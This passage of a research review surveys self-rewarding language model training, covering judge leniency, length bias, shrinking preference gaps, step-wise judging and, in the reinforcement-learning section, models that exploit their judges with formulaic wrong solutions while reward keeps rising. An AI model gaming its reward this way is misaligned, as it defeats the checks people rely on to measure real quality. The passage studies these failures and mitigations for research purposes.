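The judge's agreement with people peaked in the second round of meta-rewarding and then fell back to where it had started, while the model's win rate kept rising. Wu and colleagues suggest that agreement fell because the model's replies had become less like the human-written ones in the test. The replies may have improved, since even a mediocre judge can pick out some better ones. But the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on pairs the judge had selected also rose over the four rounds, from 61.7% to 64.5%. Because GPT-4 also judged the benchmark, part of the higher win rate may reflect preferences that language models share with each other but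 not with people.

The new training also made the judge more lenient, a form of reward inflation. When Wu and colleagues had successive judges score replies from the same fixed model, the average rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. The likely cause is that the meta-judge favored higher scores, so training on its choices rewarded leniency. It chose the grading with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two gradings gave the same score, it also chose the one shown first more often, rising from 48% to 88% of the time.

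When scores average 4.7 on a five-point scale, they have little room to rise. The judge gave fractional scores such as 4.75, although the rubric specified whole points, and this partly eased the problem. Wu and colleagues still list early score saturation as a limitation.

Gains in single replies didn't extend to conversation. On MT-Bench, meta-rewarding raised the original Llama model's first-turn score from 8.32 to 8.74, but the second-turn score fell from 7.91 to 7.84. With ordinary self-rewarding, the second-turn score ended at 7.68. All the training data consisted of single requests and replies.

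### Replies that keep getting longer

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral 7B Instruct and reported the win rate with and without adjusting for length.

| Rounds of self-rewarding | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
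| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The unadjusted figures show steady progress. The adjusted figures show the model improving in the first round and then losing nearly all of that gain. Yuan and colleagues did not adjust their headline win rates this way, so it is unclear how much of their improvement would remain if they had.

Wu and colleagues counteract the judge's preference for length when they choose the pairs. They treat all replies near the top score as equally good and take the shortest of them as the preferred reply. A reply with score s qualifies if

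$$s \ge (1-\rho)\,s_{\max} + \rho\,s_{\min}$$

- s_max and s_min are the highest and lowest scores among the replies to the same request.
- ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the width of the top group. At 0, only the highest score counts.

For the dispreferred reply, a matching rule picks the longest one from an equally wide range of scores at the bottom. If scores run from 3.0 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4, the top group includes every reply that scores at least 4.08, so a short reply that scores 4.1 can replace a long one that scores 4.8 as the preferred reply.

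They tested several settings for the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding.

| Setting | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fourth round | 34.9% | 34.6% | 1,967 |
| ρ = 0 | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |
| Discard pairs with a preferred reply over 2,500 characters | 32.9% | 33.3% | 1,982 |

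The rule clearly controls length, but its effect on adjusted quality in this round is small enough to be due to chance. It also leaves the judge's bias in place. In the meta-rewarding runs, Wu and colleagues raised ρ from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the fourth, and a higher ρ means ignoring more of the information in the scores.

An outside judge isn't necessarily better in this respect. When Wu and colleagues chose first-round pairs with Starling-RM-34B, a reward model more than four times the size of their own model, the length-controlled win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for meta-rewarding. They suspect that Starling also has a length bias.

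### Pairs that become too similar

As the model improves, its worst replies improve along with its best. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) measured this with Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o mini to score the replies so that changes in the model's own judging would not affect the result. Over four rounds, the score gap between preferred and dispreferred replies shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two became more alike.

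A judge is more likely to misorder a pair when the real difference between the two is smaller. By the formula in the theory section, a judge with a noise of one point misorders 24% of pairs that differ by one point. If the difference shrinks to a ninth of a point, the judge misorders 47%, which is little better than tossing a coin.

Wang and colleagues emphasise another problem, which would remain even if every pair were in the right order. DPO changes the model's weights according to the gradient of its loss, which for one pair is

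$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\big[1-\sigma(\hat r)\big]\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

- r̂ is β times the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO loss, g(x, y_w) − g(x, y_l).
- The first bracket lies between 0 and 1, and is large when the model orders the pair wrongly.
- The second bracket is the change that would make the preferred reply more likely, minus the change that would do the same for the dispreferred one.

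If the two replies are nearly the same, those two changes nearly cancel and the model learns little from the pair. Wang and colleagues prove that the second bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the replies' internal representations. The constant depends on the pair, so the proof doesn't establish how quickly learning fades. In their experiment, ordinary self-rewarding improved on AlpacaEval in all four rounds, but its Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores fell in the fourth.

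Their remedy takes the two replies from different stages of training:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven replies to a request, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's highest-scoring reply becomes the preferred one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen, which may come from the initial model, becomes the dispreferred one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more replies.
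4. If the best of these scores higher than the preferred reply, it takes its place. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

Each round of this method trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval for each method's best round, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Start | Self-rewarding | Temporal self-rewarding |
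|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% |

The advantage is large for the models with seven or eight billion parameters, modest at 70 billion and absent at three billion. Most of the advantage comes from the old replies. Without the future model, Llama 3.1 8B reached 25.7% after four rounds, a gain of 5.8 points over ordinary self-rewarding, compared with 8.0 points when the future model was included.

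When versions are mixed, the current model compares its own text with an older model's, so a bias toward its own style no longer cancels out within the pair. That bias can affect which reply wins, and DPO may partly train the model to sound different from its older version. Tests with answer keys avoid this problem, but the gains on them are smaller. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B went from 53.0% to 56.3%, compared with 55.0% for ordinary self-rewarding. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, it went from 50.5% to 54.4%, compared with 51.9%.

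### Two judgments inside one model

A model trained with DPO can rank replies by the scores it gives when prompted to act as a judge, or by its *implicit reward*, which is β times the log ratio g(x, y) from the DPO loss. These rankings can differ. If training has doubled the probability of reply A and left that of reply B unchanged, the implicit reward favours A, but the model may still give B the higher score when prompted to judge them.

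When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with ordinary self-rewarding, the two rankings disagreed on about half of all pairs. On newly generated pairs, disagreement rose from 49.5% in the first round to 52.5% in the third. This is about the rate expected by chance, so one ranking gave practically no information about the other. The simpler explanation is that the judge was guessing, since its accuracy was only about 50% on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known better answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that the judge may have improved since it labelled the earlier data.

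Self-Consistent Internal Rewards starts with two randomly chosen replies and no label for which is better. At each training step, the model estimates which reply is better in two ways, one of which is prompting. If one estimate's confidence is above 70%, training moves the other towards it. DPO uses only the pairs on which the two estimates agree. The prompted estimate is averaged over two wordings of the prompt and both orders of the replies. Later rounds add a length penalty.

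| Source of the preference, Mistral 7B | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted score (ordinary self-rewarding) | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward alone | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Outside reward model (Skywork-Reward-8B) | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Both internal estimates, made consistent | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

These are length-controlled win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. Mistral 7B Instruct, a stronger starting point, went from 22.1% to 35.0% with the new method.

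When Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round with one component removed at a time, the win rate fell by between 1.1 and 2.5 points, so no single component explains the result. It fell most when they removed the consistency training or the restriction to agreed pairs. Replies still doubled in length over the three rounds, from 953 to 1,941 characters.

Two estimates from the same weights can agree and both be wrong, and training them to agree could spread an error from one to the other. The RewardBench results are somewhat reassuring, since the model's choices were more accurate where the two estimates matched, but those may also be the easier pairs.

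An outside judge can do better than the model itself, depending on the judge. Skywork beat ordinary self-rewarding but lost to the consistent version. Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own scores with those of Auto-J, a judging model. Its 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging and its 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better, with both ordinary and temporal self-rewarding. So the gains in these experiments don't depend on the model judging itself.

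### Judging mathematics one step at a time

Yuan and colleagues' model got slightly worse at grade-school mathematics over its two rounds. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a single score for a long solution is too coarse and too hard to assign. In their test, GPT-4o agreed with people at a rate of 0.88 when comparing two candidate steps and 0.32 when scoring whole solutions. Part of that difference comes from the format, because random guessing would match people half the time on a choice between two steps but rarely on a score. GPT-4o was also more consistent with itself when comparing steps (0.84) than when scoring solutions (0.72).

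In one method, the model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares them in pairs. The candidates with the most and fewest wins form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the one with the most. DPO then trains the model on these single-step pairs.

The method needs a lot of supervision before it begins. OpenAI's o1 model divided 28,889 existing solutions into steps. It also wrote more than 4,000 example judgments, which Zhang and colleagues kept only if they matched a reward model trained on PRM800K, a dataset of labelled reasoning steps.

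They ran three rounds with two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. Their average covers six benchmarks, but two are small competition exams, where one problem changes the score by 2.5 or 3.3 points, so the last two columns average only the four larger benchmarks.

| Model and method | Six benchmarks, before | Six benchmarks, after | Four larger, before | Four larger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, scores for whole answers | 51.9% | 53.1% | 64.1% | 65.0% |
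| 7B, comparison of steps | 51.3% | 55.7% | 64.0% | 66.5% |
| 72B, scores for whole answers | 57.1% | 55.8% | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| 72B, comparison of steps | 55.9% | 60.6% | 69.3% | 70.6% |

Step-by-step judging gives better results in every comparison, but the gain on the larger benchmarks is 1.3 points for the larger model and about 2.5 for the smaller one. The 72B model's apparent decline under ordinary self-rewarding comes mostly from a few competition problems.

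Judging accuracy hardly changed during the three rounds of self-training. Training on the example judgments had already raised the 7B model's accuracy on 500 held-out pairs of steps from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after self-training it was 92.2%. The 72B model's accuracy was 95.6% both before and after self-training. As in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the improvement in judging came from the supervised examples.

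The model also came to write fewer, longer steps. On the MATH benchmark, the 72B model's average solution went from 8.4 steps of about 61 tokens to 5.5 steps of about 97, so the total length barely changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge's preferences. A judge's bias towards length can evidently affect whatever unit it compares, such as a single step.

### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

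Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the scores than a few rounds of DPO. The model writes new answers throughout training and is trained on their scores, so it has many more chances to produce answers the judge overrates and be rewarded for them.

He et al. compared majority voting, which rewards an answer for matching the model's most common one, with training on the correct answers. On three benchmarks, majority voting did as well or better at first. Accuracy then declined, both on the benchmarks and in the labels the vote assigned, while the reward kept rising. This happened with every combination of training settings they tried, though the most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* also reports a collapse under majority voting.

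The amount and variety of training data affect when collapse happens. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites earlier evidence that collapse depends on dataset size and that models with less settled initial answers do worse. It also analyzes how training on one problem affects others and derives a size threshold.

Unlike majority voting, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* prompts the model to judge its own solution, which makes it closer to the loop of Yuan and colleagues. The model reads its solution and answers the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to above 90%, staying close to that of an otherwise identical model trained on the correct answers.

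When training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with repeated final answers or claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion, and the judge rewarded them.

The same work tested three possible protections:

- **A frozen judge.** Using a fixed copy of the starting model made little difference to accuracy during the early gains. With frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 models as judges, accuracy peaked and then declined, so a judge doesn't have to change for a model to exploit it.
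- **Several judges.** The average over the model itself and three frozen models from other families gave a smoother reward, but accuracy still collapsed. The reward averages logarithms, which penalises an answer heavily if even one judge firmly rejects it. The model nonetheless found wrong solutions that most of the judges endorsed.
- **Some known answers.** Showing the judge the correct answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable. Showing it for 1% allowed only a slight decline.

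The last result is encouraging because it required few labels, although it comes from problems with a single correct number. Stopping training when validation accuracy starts to fall also avoids the damage, but that requires labels too.

Updating the judge can help if the task keeps changing. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes a system in which one component writes progressively harder problems, a solver answers them and a judge assigns the rewards. When the judge stayed fixed, the solver learned to exploit it. Training the judge on real or self-generated data substantially reduced the problem. In the GSM8K result, by contrast, updating the judge made little difference, probably because the problems did not get harder during training.

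In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), models learn from tasks they generate themselves, and a gate filters the data. With the starting model held constant, how often the gate let through data it should have rejected determined whether training collapsed.

### Which results apply to one-pass data

A one-pass pipeline goes through the loop once, so the first round of each experiment is the most relevant to it. The table gives length-controlled win rates for ordinary self-rewarding. The studies used different GPT judges, so figures are comparable only within a row.

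| Model | Start | After one round | After the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Wu and colleagues) | 25.5% | 26.9% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Wang and colleagues) | 8.7% | 13.3% | 19.9% |
| Mistral 7B (Zhou and colleagues) | 10.7% | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (Zhou and colleagues) | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.0% |

All four models improved after one round, including the two that later lost the gain. This is moderate evidence that a single batch of self-scored pairs can be useful, though GPT models did the final judging.

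The Colorado State pipeline avoids the failures that build up over rounds because GPT-4o's weights never change. GPT-4o can't become more lenient, as Wu and colleagues' judge did, and its best and worst interventions can't grow more alike from one round to the next. The pipeline therefore doesn't need temporal self-rewarding.

Length bias is a concern even with a single round of training because it appears immediately. Replies grew by 42% in Yuan and colleagues' first round and by 24% in Zhou and colleagues' test of Mistral 7B Instruct. In the simulated Weights Task data, the preferred interventions are a third longer than the dispreferred ones, so a model trained on that single batch could learn to favour longer interventions. Choosing the shorter of two interventions with similar scores would be a simple precaution.

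The results on judging also apply to dialogue. The wording of the judge prompt made a large difference even before any self-training. GPT-4o, the judge in the friction pipeline, agreed with people more when it compared small pieces of work than when it scored whole solutions. That test used mathematics, and a friction intervention is already short, so the benefit for dialogue could be smaller.

The relevance of the collapse seen in reinforcement learning depends on how the developer uses the scores. During DPO on a fixed set of pairs, the judge scores no new text, so the trained model can learn the judge's existing biases but can't search for new ones to exploit. If the developer instead trains a reward model on the pairs and runs reinforcement learning against it, the model can search for new biases, and training can collapse as it did with the frozen judges on GSM8K.
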